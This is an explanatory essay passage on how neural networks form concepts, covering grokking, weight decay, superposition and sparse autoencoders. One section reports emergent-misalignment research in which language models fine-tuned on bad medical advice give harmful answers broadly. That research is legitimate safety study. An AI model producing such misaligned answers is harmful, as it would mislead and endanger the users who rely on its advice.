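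2. The middle layers combine these coordinates into cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*). These are the coordinates of the point at the sum of the two angles.
3. For each possible answer *c*, the last weights compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.
4. The network adds up these scores for several frequencies.

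At a frequency of 1, each number is about 3.19 degrees further round the circle than the last. The number 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 20 is at 63.7 degrees, which add up to 382.3 degrees. That is the same position as 22.3 degrees, where 7 is. The network needs no separate rule for starting again at 0 because a full turn changes nothing. But with this frequency alone, the wrong answer 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, which scores 1. The network in the main experiment used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours score about −2.

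Nobody gave the model the idea of a position on a circle, and the idea meets both of Freiesleben's conditions for a concept. The predicted sines and cosines accounted for over 90 per cent of the variation along the ten directions that the last weights use. When Nanda and colleagues removed these directions from the middle layer's activity, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a uniform guess would give. Removing everything except these directions halved the loss.

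Networks that use the circle can still differ in the rest of their solution. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* recounts that simple one-layer networks without attention learned about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, while one-layer transformers learned far fewer. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the features to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random starting weights give some parts of a network an advantage.

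To find when the mechanism formed, Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the outputs at each stage and measured the training loss, which shows how well the network does by memorising. They also measured the loss with only those frequencies present. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, it gradually relied less on memorised answers and more on the circle, but its loss on new sums hardly changed. That loss fell suddenly over the next few thousand passes, as the sum of squared weights dropped sharply. The jump in accuracy therefore came when the network lost its memorised answers, well after the circle had begun to form. Without weight decay or some other penalty, the networks never generalised.

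### A critical number of examples

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason why weight decay would favour the general mechanism. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower its loss by making its answers more confident, which usually takes larger weights. The paper calls a mechanism efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. A memorising mechanism has to store something about every new example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows. A general mechanism already gets the new examples right, so the weights it needs stay the same size.

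Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising adds 0.5 to the sum of squared weights for every example, while the general mechanism adds 600 in total.

| Training examples | Cost of memorising | Cost of the general mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 600 |
| 1,200 | 600 | 600 |
| 3,800 | 1,900 | 600 |

The critical dataset size is 1,200. Memorising has a smaller weight penalty than the general mechanism below that size and a larger one above it. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles both penalties, so the critical size stays the same. Both mechanisms can fit the training data perfectly, but they differ in their weight penalty. In the experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues, by contrast, models eventually memorised because doing so gave a lower loss.

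The efficiency argument explains which mechanism the network ends up using. To explain why generalisation is delayed, Varma and colleagues also assume that the network learns the general mechanism more slowly. They built a simple simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct on all the data and one correct only on the training data, and let gradient descent adjust the strength of each. Grokking appeared when the general table needed smaller weights for the same output but was slower to learn. When both tables were equally fast to learn, the network generalised straight away, and when the general table needed larger weights, the network never generalised.

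They then tested the argument on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers to isolate memorising. To isolate the general mechanism, they used large training sets and kept only networks whose outputs came almost entirely from sines and cosines. To give equally confident answers, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the number of examples grew, but the networks using the general mechanism did not. For both kinds of network, the size of the weights needed varied widely with the random starting weights.

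The theory also predicts that a network will return to memorising if its training set shrinks below the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the sums, then continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell from almost perfect to almost zero. The results were nearly the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts. The second stage contained no new examples, so the usual explanation for forgetting in networks, that new material displaces the old, cannot apply.

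Near the critical size, a network might end up with a mixture of both mechanisms. In 200 runs with slightly more data than the critical size, at least six clearly settled at an intermediate accuracy, such as 83 per cent. The theory allows this result but doesn't require it. In the simulation, the penalty could produce either a mixture or a single mechanism, depending on how steeply the size of the weights must rise as a mechanism gets stronger, much as in the example with two signals.

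*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) also measured a threshold of this kind in a model with only 12,000 parameters, and related it to the critical size of Varma and colleagues. The tests are strong evidence that the size of the weights each solution needs determines the outcome in these tasks when there is weight decay. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation is incomplete because grokking also occurs without weight decay.

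### Grokking without the penalty

Rounding errors may be why networks fail to generalise in many experiments without weight decay. A classifier usually turns its output scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 0.0000001 to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. So if the right answer's score exceeds every other score by about 17, rounding removes the other exponentials from the sum. The computed probability of the right answer is then exactly 1, the loss on that example is exactly 0, and the network learns almost nothing more from it.

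Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, showed that grokking tasks drive networks into this state. Once a network gets every training example right, the gradient mainly scales up all the scores, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. When they replaced the exponential with a slower-growing function, networks that had stayed at chance on new sums generalised without any penalty, even though their weights grew substantially. In another experiment, they removed the part of the gradient that only scales up the scores, and the networks generalised without the long delay.

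These results weaken the inference from the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, whose networks needed a penalty to generalise. Weight decay may have helped those networks partly by keeping the scores small enough for the computer's arithmetic. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports grokking in modular arithmetic without weight decay and with growing weights, and concludes that neither weight decay nor shrinking weights is fundamental to it. But growing weights alone do not refute the efficiency argument, because efficiency concerns the size of the weights relative to the scores. A network can become more efficient while its weights grow if its scores grow faster.

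Penalties on quantities other than the squared weights can also produce grokking. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values. The networks again generalised after a delay, while the sum of the squared weights rose.

Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent also favors efficient mechanisms, though less strongly than weight decay does, and that this adds to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) likewise notes that the transition tends to come much later and be less sharp without it. The effect of gradient descent is harder to test because an experimenter can't set its strength directly, as they can with weight decay.

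*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) explains the delay differently. It argues that a network first fits the data with its initial features, which hardly change in this "lazy" phase, and learns useful features only later. On this account, weight decay matters because it pushes the network out of the lazy phase.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, analyse a model in which a delay occurs even without weight decay. One input feature always indicates the label but is very weak, while hundreds of stronger features are pure noise. The model can quickly use the noise to fit most of the training labels. It learns the useful feature slowly because the gradient for that feature is proportional to its size, ε. Where the examples outnumber the noise features, the final share of the label that comes from the useful feature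 is approximately

1 − λ/(εq)

or zero if this is negative. Here λ is the strength of weight decay, and *q* is the part of the labels that the noise features cannot fit. In one experiment, 360 noise features could fit about 90 per cent of the variation in 400 labels, so *q* was about 0.1. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, the useful feature supplies about 90 per cent of the label. With λ = 0.001, it supplies nothing, and the model never generalises.

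Weight decay prevents generalisation in the second case because the network needs large weights to use the useful feature. The feature's signal passes through two weights in a row, so the smallest possible sum of their squares is proportional to 1/ε. Multiplying the feature's input by ten would reduce this minimum to a tenth, although the rule for using the feature would be no simpler. The size of the weights a solution needs therefore depends on how strongly a feature appears in the input as well as on what the network has to compute.

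### What weight decay does after the fit

Weight decay may also help to create the general mechanism in the first place. Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, point out that a network with weight decay never fits its targets exactly, even if every answer is right. In the networks they analyse, the remaining error is largest, relative to the target, for patterns that the current features represent poorly. If Λ is the strength with which the features represent a pattern, the share of the pattern that remains as error is

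2λ/(Λ + 2λ)

for a network with one hidden layer. At λ = 0.01, this is about 2 per cent for a pattern with a strength of 1 and 50 per cent for one with a strength of 0.02. The error that remains keeps changing the features. In modular addition, it can strengthen the sines and cosines that the task needs until they are strong enough to produce correct answers to new sums. In this theory, the penalty creates the pressure to learn new features, as well as favouring cheap solutions once they exist.

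The theory predicts that doubling either the learning rate or the weight decay halves the delay, as long as the decay is weak. Pracher and colleagues found this pattern across grids of 84 by 90 settings for a simple network and 42 by 45 for a transformer. Stronger decay prevented the networks from generalising, and still stronger decay prevented them from fitting the training data. Pracher and colleagues note that the timing alone does not establish their explanation, because linear models with fixed features can follow the same rule. They found stronger evidence in the simple network, where sine and cosine patterns continued to develop after it had fitted the training data.

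The exact relation may depend on the experiment. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a formula to 297 runs that grokked and found that the time to generalise was proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −0.64, so doubling the decay shortens the time by about 36 per cent rather than by half. The time depended more steeply on the share of the data used for training.

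If the general mechanism is also simpler, a network's complexity should fall when it generalises. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) estimated complexity by removing detail from the weights, as long as the training loss hardly changed, and measuring the size of the compressed file that remained. The file grew while the networks memorised and shrank as they generalised. In networks trained without a regularisation penalty, the file stayed large and the networks never generalised. DeMoss and colleagues designed their penalty to lower complexity, so the fall is less informative than the generalisation that came with it.

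They designed their own penalty because small weights can still contain a lot of information. Halving the range of a weight saves only one bit if the precision stays the same, while stating the weight a thousand times more precisely takes about ten more bits. Their method therefore adds noise to the weights during training, which makes fine detail useless, and penalises the number of independent directions that the weight matrices use. Complexity does not always rise and then fall, since the estimated complexity of the Pythia models that Urdshals and colleagues studied rose during training.

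### Categories that form first and fade later

In some tasks, networks learn general categories before they memorise, even with no penalty on the weights. In *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) trained small transformers without weight decay on artificial languages. In the first language, any of 50 words in category M could precede any of 50 words in category N, and categories P and Q were related in the same way. The training data contained about 80 per cent of the possible pairs. To predict the rest, a model had to learn which words belonged to the same category.

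A model with 32-dimensional embeddings predicted the right category almost perfectly in unseen pairs after about 1,000 steps. The researchers also tested artificial words whose embeddings lay on a line between the average M word and the average P word. Predictions changed smoothly from N to Q along this line, so the model's categories covered regions of the embedding space that contained no real words. In a model with 128 dimensions, this structure appeared by step 300 but disappeared much later in the 500,000 steps of training. The model then no longer predicted an N word even after the average M word, although its predictions for real M words remained fairly good.

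The researchers used a second language to measure memorisation in bits. It had 100,000 possible five-word sequences, each with an extra word before or after it, and half of the sequences appeared in training. A model that has learned only the grammar needs 20.93 bits to encode a complete string. Three models of different sizes moved towards this figure, at first equally for familiar and unfamiliar strings. The smallest stayed near it, but the two larger ones then needed fewer bits for familiar strings and more for unfamiliar ones. This gap was widest in the largest model.

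General categories can therefore form without weight decay. This is consistent with the efficiency argument, which requires the general mechanism to be slower to learn only where grokking occurs. In these languages, each word appears in many different combinations, so the categories are a much stronger pattern than any single sequence, and the order of learning resembles the one that Saxe and colleagues derived for linear networks. The study did not include a comparison group with weight decay, so we don't know whether a penalty would have preserved the categories. In modular arithmetic, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) also found that networks without weight decay lost their ability to generalise after very long training, even though their training data had not changed.

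The late memorisation is also consistent with the description-length account. Knowing which half of the sequences appeared in training saves at most one bit per familiar string. Listing that half takes about 100,000 bits, but the training set contained a million strings, so the list could shorten the total code by about 900,000 bits. The shortest code for the training data would therefore include the list, even though the list worsens predictions for unfamiliar strings.

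### When the general solution is the harmful one

We want a model to learn the general mechanism in modular addition, but we may want to avoid it in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, study language models that become harmful in many areas after fine-tuning on harmful examples from only one. For instance, a model that has learned to give bad medical advice may also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to medicine. Experts surveyed before the first results appeared had not expected this.

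The finished models contain a corresponding internal distinction. Earlier work, including Soligo, Turner and colleagues' *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, found a direction in the models' activations that researchers could use to produce or suppress the behaviour. The direction helps explain how the behaviour works, but not why fine-tuning on medical advice leads to it.

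The same lead authors studied that question in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones. Adding good advice from other fields did not separate the two behaviours. With one part bad advice to five parts good, the model still became generally misaligned. With one part bad to twelve parts good, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

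To obtain a narrow solution, the researchers penalised differences between the fine-tuned and original models' answers outside medicine, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker penalty, some models seemed equally harmless on the general questions but became misaligned when the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights. These models had learned the general behaviour too weakly for it to show before the scaling.

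The researchers compared general and narrow solutions in three set-ups. One added a single fixed vector to the activity of a middle layer. The other two added small trainable matrices, called adapters, to that layer's weights, with either one or 32 independent directions. In each set-up, they scaled the learned numbers up and down and measured the loss on the bad medical advice. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and even then their loss was higher than that of the general solutions.

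They tested stability by replacing part of each solution with noise. If x is the solution and y is noise at right angles to it, the altered version is

√(1 − ε²) x + εy

With ε = 0.6, for example, it keeps 80 per cent of the original solution. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster in every set-up. When the researchers continued training from narrow solutions without the divergence penalty, the models became generally misaligned again.

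The model could also learn the narrow behaviour without the divergence penalty if the researchers trained it repeatedly on only a few examples of bad advice. About four examples worked for the smaller adapter and 15 to 25 for the larger one. This result resembles the critical dataset size of Varma and colleagues. A narrow solution may need smaller weights when it has to cover very few cases. However, these models gave bad medical advice much less often, and some gave all their misaligned answers in Mandarin.

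This comparison is less clean than the one in modular addition, where both mechanisms can fit the training data perfectly, so a preference for small weights can decide between them. Here the general solution also fits better, which could favour it even without such a preference. The narrow solution's higher loss also comes partly from the extra requirement imposed during training, so a model should tend to move away from that solution once the requirement is removed. The experiments show that ordinary fine-tuning favours the general solution over the narrow ones the researchers found, but a better narrow solution might exist.

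In the discussion below the research update, one of the researchers suggested why the general solution might fit better. A narrow model has to recognise that a question is medical before it gives bad advice, and the usual loss heavily penalises occasional failures. Suppose the general model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit each. A narrow model gives 95 per cent of them a probability of 0.6, but fails to recognise the other 5 per cent as medical and gives them only 0.001. Its average probability is higher, at 0.57, but its average loss is also higher, at about 1.2 bits. Another participant objected that language models should have little trouble recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. The researchers had not yet tested the suggestion.

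A rival explanation relies on description length. Another language model, GPT-4o, had written the bad advice after a short instruction to be subtly misaligned. One commenter argued that this instruction may be easier to learn than a longer one that limits the behaviour to medicine. The commenter also suggested that models learn an overall change in behaviour faster than a rule that depends on the input. Either effect could lead to the general solution even if that solution had no advantage in weights.

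The mixed datasets can help separate these explanations. When five-sixths of the advice is good, a model that is misaligned everywhere fits most of the data worse, so the argument about missed medical questions no longer clearly explains general misalignment, which still occurred. Comparing the losses of the general and narrow solutions on that mixture would show whether the general one still fits better or is learned for another reason.

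The size of the weight change needed for the general solution also depends on what the model learned before fine-tuning. The general solution changed the model's answers about twice as much as the narrow one, even on medical questions. The researchers suggest that the model may already represent misalignment well, so a small change in the right direction has a large effect. They leave open why training on ordinary text makes such a broad concept so easy to use.

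## More features than dimensions

The fine-tuned models in the previous experiments represented misalignment as a direction in their activity. A language model may represent many other features as directions too, but a layer whose activity is a list of *m* numbers has only *m* directions at right angles to one another. The layer can hold more features if their directions overlap, but activity along one direction then also shows up along others. Researchers call this arrangement superposition and the resulting errors interference.

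### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn this arrangement. The input *x* is a list of *n* features. Each feature is usually zero and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers, h = Wx, where each column of W is the direction for one feature. It then tries to recover the input as

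x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between directions, which determine how much each feature leaks into the outputs for the others. The bias *b* adds a constant to each output. The loss for an input is Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature *i*.

With 20 features and five dimensions, a version without the ReLU always stored only the five most important features. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active, but it stored more as the features became rarer.

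When five equally important, rare features share two dimensions, their directions form a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. Suppose every direction has length 1, the bias is zero, and only feature A is active, with strength 1.

| Feature | Angle from A | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| B and E | 72° | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| C and D | 144° | −0.81 | 0 |

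The ReLU removes the negative overlaps, so the only errors are the false outputs for B and E. The total squared error is 2 × 0.31², or about 0.19. If the network instead stored only A and B, at right angles, it would make no error on those two and an error of 1 on each of the other three, for an average of 0.6. Adding a bias of −0.1 to the pentagon lowers the false outputs to 0.21 and the correct one to 0.9, which halves its error.

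The arrangement works less well when several features are active at once. If A and C both have a strength of 1, their vectors add up to one that points in B's direction. The output for B, which is absent, is 0.62, while the outputs for A and C are only 0.19 each.

### When sharing a dimension lowers the loss

We can calculate the trade-off exactly for two features and one dimension. The network can store one feature and ignore the other, or it can give them opposite directions, 1 and −1. With opposite directions, the ReLU recovers either feature perfectly when it occurs alone. When both occur at full strength, they cancel, so both outputs are zero and the squared error is 2.

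Suppose two features always have a strength of 1 when active. One is active with probability *p* and the other, independently, with a smaller probability *q*. Sharing the dimension then gives an average loss of 2*pq*. Ignoring the rarer feature gives an average loss of *q*(1 − *q*), because the best constant guess for it is *q*. Sharing is therefore better when 2*p* + *q* is less than 1.

| Frequency of the two features | Loss if the network stores only the more frequent one | Loss if they share |
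|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.0475 | 0.0050 |
| 10% and 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0020 |
| 60% and 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0120 |

Two rare features can share a dimension because they seldom collide. A feature active in 60 per cent of inputs would collide with most appearances of the other feature, so the network has a lower loss if it gives the frequent feature the whole dimension and leaves out the other. Importance has a similar effect. If the more frequent feature in the second row were ten times as important, the loss from a collision would be 11 instead of 2. The average loss from sharing would then be 0.011, and the more frequent feature would get the dimension to itself.

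Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this problem with many combinations of feature rarity and importance. The networks switched sharply between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension, much as the team's calculations had predicted. The researchers also varied how often one feature in the pentagon occurred. When it became more frequent, the other features' directions moved away from it. When it became rarer, they moved closer, until its vector suddenly shrank to zero and the other four features formed two opposite pairs.

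*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studies much larger versions of the same model. One experiment varied the number of dimensions available to 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, with an average of 50 active in each input. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with directions of almost zero length. Because the features were statistically identical, the theory can predict how many a network will store but not which ones.

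Wider networks stored more features, until at a critical width they stored all of them. If Ē is the average number of active features, this width grows roughly in proportion to

Ē × log(n/Ē)

The total number of features, *n*, therefore matters much less than how many are active at once. With 50 active features, raising *n* from 10,000 to 100,000 increases the critical width by only about 43 per cent. When features differed in frequency, the networks tended to store the more frequent ones first and gave them more room.

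### What packing can and cannot explain

The model gives reasons why a network stores some features and ignores others, and why it stores some more cleanly than others. It also gives a reason why single units often respond to several unrelated things, which makes the units hard to interpret.

We can rotate the basic model's hidden activity without changing any output, as in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, so nothing makes features line up with individual units. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks with a ReLU on each hidden unit. With ten frequent features and five units, some units responded to a single feature. As the features became rarer, more units responded to several. But such units don't prove superposition, because units in a network with random weights can also respond to several things.

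Superposition also made the networks more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input. An attacker can slightly change many overlapping features so that their interference adds up in one important output.

However, the researchers choose the features before training, and the loss directly rewards the network for recovering each one. The model can therefore explain how a network packs features that are worth storing, but not why a network trained to predict text or label pictures learns to distinguish those features.

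"Toy Models of Superposition" comes closest to explaining the origin of a distinction in its treatment of correlated features. If two features are strongly correlated and the network has room for only one, it stores their sum as a single direction and discards the difference between them. For example, a network short of dimensions might represent fur and ears as one feature if they nearly always appeared together. The resulting distinction is coarser than those the researchers put in, but it is still built from features they supplied.

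### Evidence from language models

A language model's output matrix has a vector for every token in its vocabulary. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) treats these tokens as features. Vocabularies often have more than 50,000 tokens, while the layers have at most a few thousand dimensions, so the vectors must overlap if the model is to represent every token.

Liu and colleagues first studied a toy model in which they could control the amount of superposition. Strong weight decay made the network store few features. When they instead pushed every feature's vector towards length one, the network stored nearly all the features and had a lower loss at the same width. Keeping weights small can therefore conflict with fitting many features into few dimensions, because the penalty removes features that the network could otherwise have stored.

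The amount of superposition also changed how the loss fell as the network widened. With little superposition, the loss came mostly from ignored features, so it depended on how quickly frequencies declined from the most common feature to the rarest. With strong superposition, it came mostly from overlaps between feature directions. When many directions share *m* dimensions, their average squared overlap is about 1/*m*, and the loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/*m* over a wide range of feature frequencies.

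The researchers then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between token vectors was again roughly proportional to 1/*m*. The part of the loss that depends on model size was proportional to *m*<sup>−0.91</sup>, with an uncertainty of 0.04 in the exponent, so doubling the width reduces that part by about 47 per cent.

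The match is suggestive, but it is weak evidence about learned concepts because the tokens come from a fixed vocabulary. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, so this measurement cannot distinguish careful packing from chance. The wider models usually had more layers too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss must come from processing in those layers. They also do not explain why language models show strong superposition without any special pressure towards it.

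Guo and colleagues cite a more direct test by Sarkar and Deka (2026), who trained small models to imitate a larger one. Below a critical width, the small models' loss levelled off, which fits the idea that they had discarded features. The critical width followed the same formula as in the toy model. Guo and colleagues suggest testing their predictions in more detail with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into separate features.

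### Features on curves

The toy model gives each feature its own direction and represents an input as the sum of its features. Some concepts don't fit this description well. Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line as a position on a curve. The networks trained on modular addition arrange numbers in circles, and some language models arrange months and days of the week the same way.

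A line has only one character count at a time, and Elhage and colleagues found that features which never occur together tend to get opposing directions, since the ReLU can remove the negative overlap. But in Claude 3.5 Haiku, neighbouring counts lie close together on the curve, so they overlap strongly and positively. Nothing in the toy model's loss favours placing 42 next to 43, because it penalises mistaking 42 for 43 no less than mistaking 42 for 142. When a model is predicting a line break, mistaking 42 for 43 usually matters much less.

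One reply is that we have chosen the wrong features. Elhage and colleagues point out that whether a representation is linear depends on what we count as a feature. A position on a circle can be written as a cosine along one direction and a sine along another, so we could count those two coordinates as the features. This preserves the idea that features are directions, but not the explanation of how they share space. In the toy model, directions can overlap because features are usually zero and mostly independent. The two coordinates are rarely zero, and knowing one determines the other except for its sign.

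The counts may still share so few dimensions because dimensions are scarce, but the order of the counts comes from how they relate to one another, and the toy model leaves out those relationships. Guo and colleagues likewise list their complete reliance on linear directions as a limitation.

### Whose description becomes shorter

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained on the activity of another network. It converts each pattern of activity into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, only a few of which can be active at once. It then reconstructs the pattern by adding up one direction for each active latent. Researchers often interpret the latents as the original network's features.

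A sparse autoencoder can considerably shorten the description of a layer's activations. Suppose the layer has 4,096 dimensions and the autoencoder has 262,144 latents, of which 32 are active at a time. Identifying each active latent takes 18 bits. If recording its strength takes another 8, the whole pattern takes 32 × 26 = 832 bits. Recording all 4,096 activations at 8 bits each would take 32,768 bits. These totals leave out the bits needed to describe the autoencoder itself and to correct its reconstruction errors.

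But the language model still computes all 4,096 numbers. The autoencoder shortens the researchers' description of the model, whereas superposition reduces the number of dimensions the model itself needs. If a network stores sparse features in overlapping directions, an autoencoder may recover them. But it is trained to find short descriptions of any activity, including activity that arose in some other way. For instance, it may have to divide a curve into stretches and give each stretch its own latent. The number of latents is not evidence of superposition, because the researchers choose it.

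The latents an autoencoder learns can also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one comparison, autoencoders with about 131,000 latents, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Some types of autoencoder gave more stable results than others. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the latents are a useful way to divide up a model's activity, rather than a complete list of the features it uses.

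Even with a stable set of latents, overlap makes the model as a whole harder to understand. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) consider interference between weights a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining how a model works in general.

### The assumption that short means understandable

Anyone who looks for a model's concepts this way assumes there is something understandable to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It holds that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present it as a conjecture and argue that research on the inner workings of networks cannot succeed without it.

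They link understanding to compression because a good explanation uses regularities to describe many observations briefly. They add that not every compression is an explanation, since a zip file may be no easier to understand than the original. An explanation of a network also has to be faithful: its intermediate steps must match the network's activity at each layer, and its outputs must match the network's outputs.

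"Short" also has several meanings. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to state it, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can favour different explanations. For example, an autoencoder with more latents gives an explanation that mentions more things, but it may need fewer latents to describe any one pattern.

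Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, turn the search for short explanations into an optimisation problem. They keep the model's function fixed, at least approximately, and look for a simpler way to divide it into parts. For example, if a model identifies both an animal and its colour, its original parts may mix the two tasks, while an equivalent version might have a separate part for each.

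One way to measure the length of an explanation is to add the bits needed to describe the parts and their connections to the bits needed to relate those parts to human concepts. Suppose a new way of dividing the model into parts lowers the first count from 5,000 bits to 3,000. If the second count rises from 1,000 to 2,000, the total falls from 6,000 to 5,000. If it rises to 4,000 instead, the total grows to 7,000, so the explanation is longer overall even though the parts take fewer bits to describe.

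Compression is certain to help with interpretation if the code gives shorter descriptions to the parts that people find easier to interpret, so researchers might choose a code that favours sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical parts. The proof holds even if explanatory optimism is false. If a model's parts have no simpler interpretation, the search for a shorter description should fail.

This is a sensible way to choose between explanations, but it provides no evidence that the model formed its concepts because they were economical. The function stays the same throughout the search, and the researchers' choice of code determines which versions are short. Two models could have equally short explanations even if training had favoured brevity in only one.

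### Networks that have learned nothing

To separate the effects of training from those of the autoencoder, researchers can apply the same autoencoder to a network with random weights. This network has an architecture and receives ordinary text, but it has not learned any concepts.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with the same models before training, and with copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a further control, they gave the trained models a new random vector each time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation.

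Researchers sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent based on the texts that activated it. The model then received texts with highlighted tokens and used the explanation to judge whether the highlighted tokens had activated the latent.

In many settings, trained and random networks scored similarly, especially the larger models. The control with inconsistent tokens scored close to chance. An autoencoder can therefore find readable features in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues suggest that sparse patterns already exist in the text and that random layers preserve them or make activity sparser.

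The trained and random networks did differ in whether each latent responded mainly to one token or to many. In the trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in the random ones they mostly continued to respond to one or a few. This suggests that training produced more abstract features, which the readability scores did not reflect. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

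If a feature appears only after training, training probably helped to produce it, but a shortage of dimensions need not be the reason. To test whether it is, researchers could train networks of several widths on the same text and apply the same kind of autoencoder to each network and to a random copy of it. According to the toy model, the rarest features should disappear first as the trained networks become narrower. Features that also appear in the random copies would more likely come from the text, the architecture or the autoencoder. Researchers would need several autoencoders for each network, because one might miss a feature by chance.

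## The structure of the data as a rival explanation

Heap and colleagues found readable features even in networks with random weights, so some of that structure must have come from the text. A rival explanation of learned concepts is the stronger claim that regularities in the training data determine the shape of a network's representations, and that savings in bits, weights or dimensions explain little more. On this view, a language model arranges the months in a circle because of how writers use the months' names.

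### Months on a circle

The mechanism is clearest in word embeddings. Word2vec, a widely used method from 2013, learns a vector for each word from the pairs of words that occur near each other. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out what a slightly simplified version learns. It depends on a table with one entry for every pair of words:

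M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j))

P_ij is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur near each other, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if writers chose words independently. The entry is 0 if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts, about 0.67 if they do so twice as often, and about −0.67 if half as often.

Training makes the dot product of two words' vectors match their entry in the table as closely as possible. If the vectors have *d* dimensions, the closest match uses the table's *d* strongest eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of values across the words that, when multiplied by the table, becomes a multiple of itself, and this multiple, the eigenvalue, measures the pattern's strength. On two billion tokens of Wikipedia text, the simplified method learned much the same features as word2vec, and each of the leading features corresponded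 to a recognisable topic. It learned the strongest patterns first, as did the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) applies this result to words for times and places. Suppose the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. In an invented table, the entry is 1 for a month paired with itself and halves with each month of distance, so it is 1/2 for January and December and 1/64 for January and July.

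Suppose the months are spaced 30 degrees apart around a circle, and the month at angle *a* has the value cos *a*. Its two neighbours have the values cos(*a* + 30°) and cos(*a* − 30°), which add up to 2 cos 30° × cos *a*, or about 1.73 times the month's own value. The values of the two months two places away also add up to a fixed multiple of cos *a*, as do those of the two months three places away. Multiplying this wave by the table therefore gives a multiple of the same wave, so the wave is an eigenvector. The same is true of the matching sine wave and of waves that complete several cycles in a year.

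| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Share of the variation between months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 44% |
| 2 | 0.98 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.61 | 13% |
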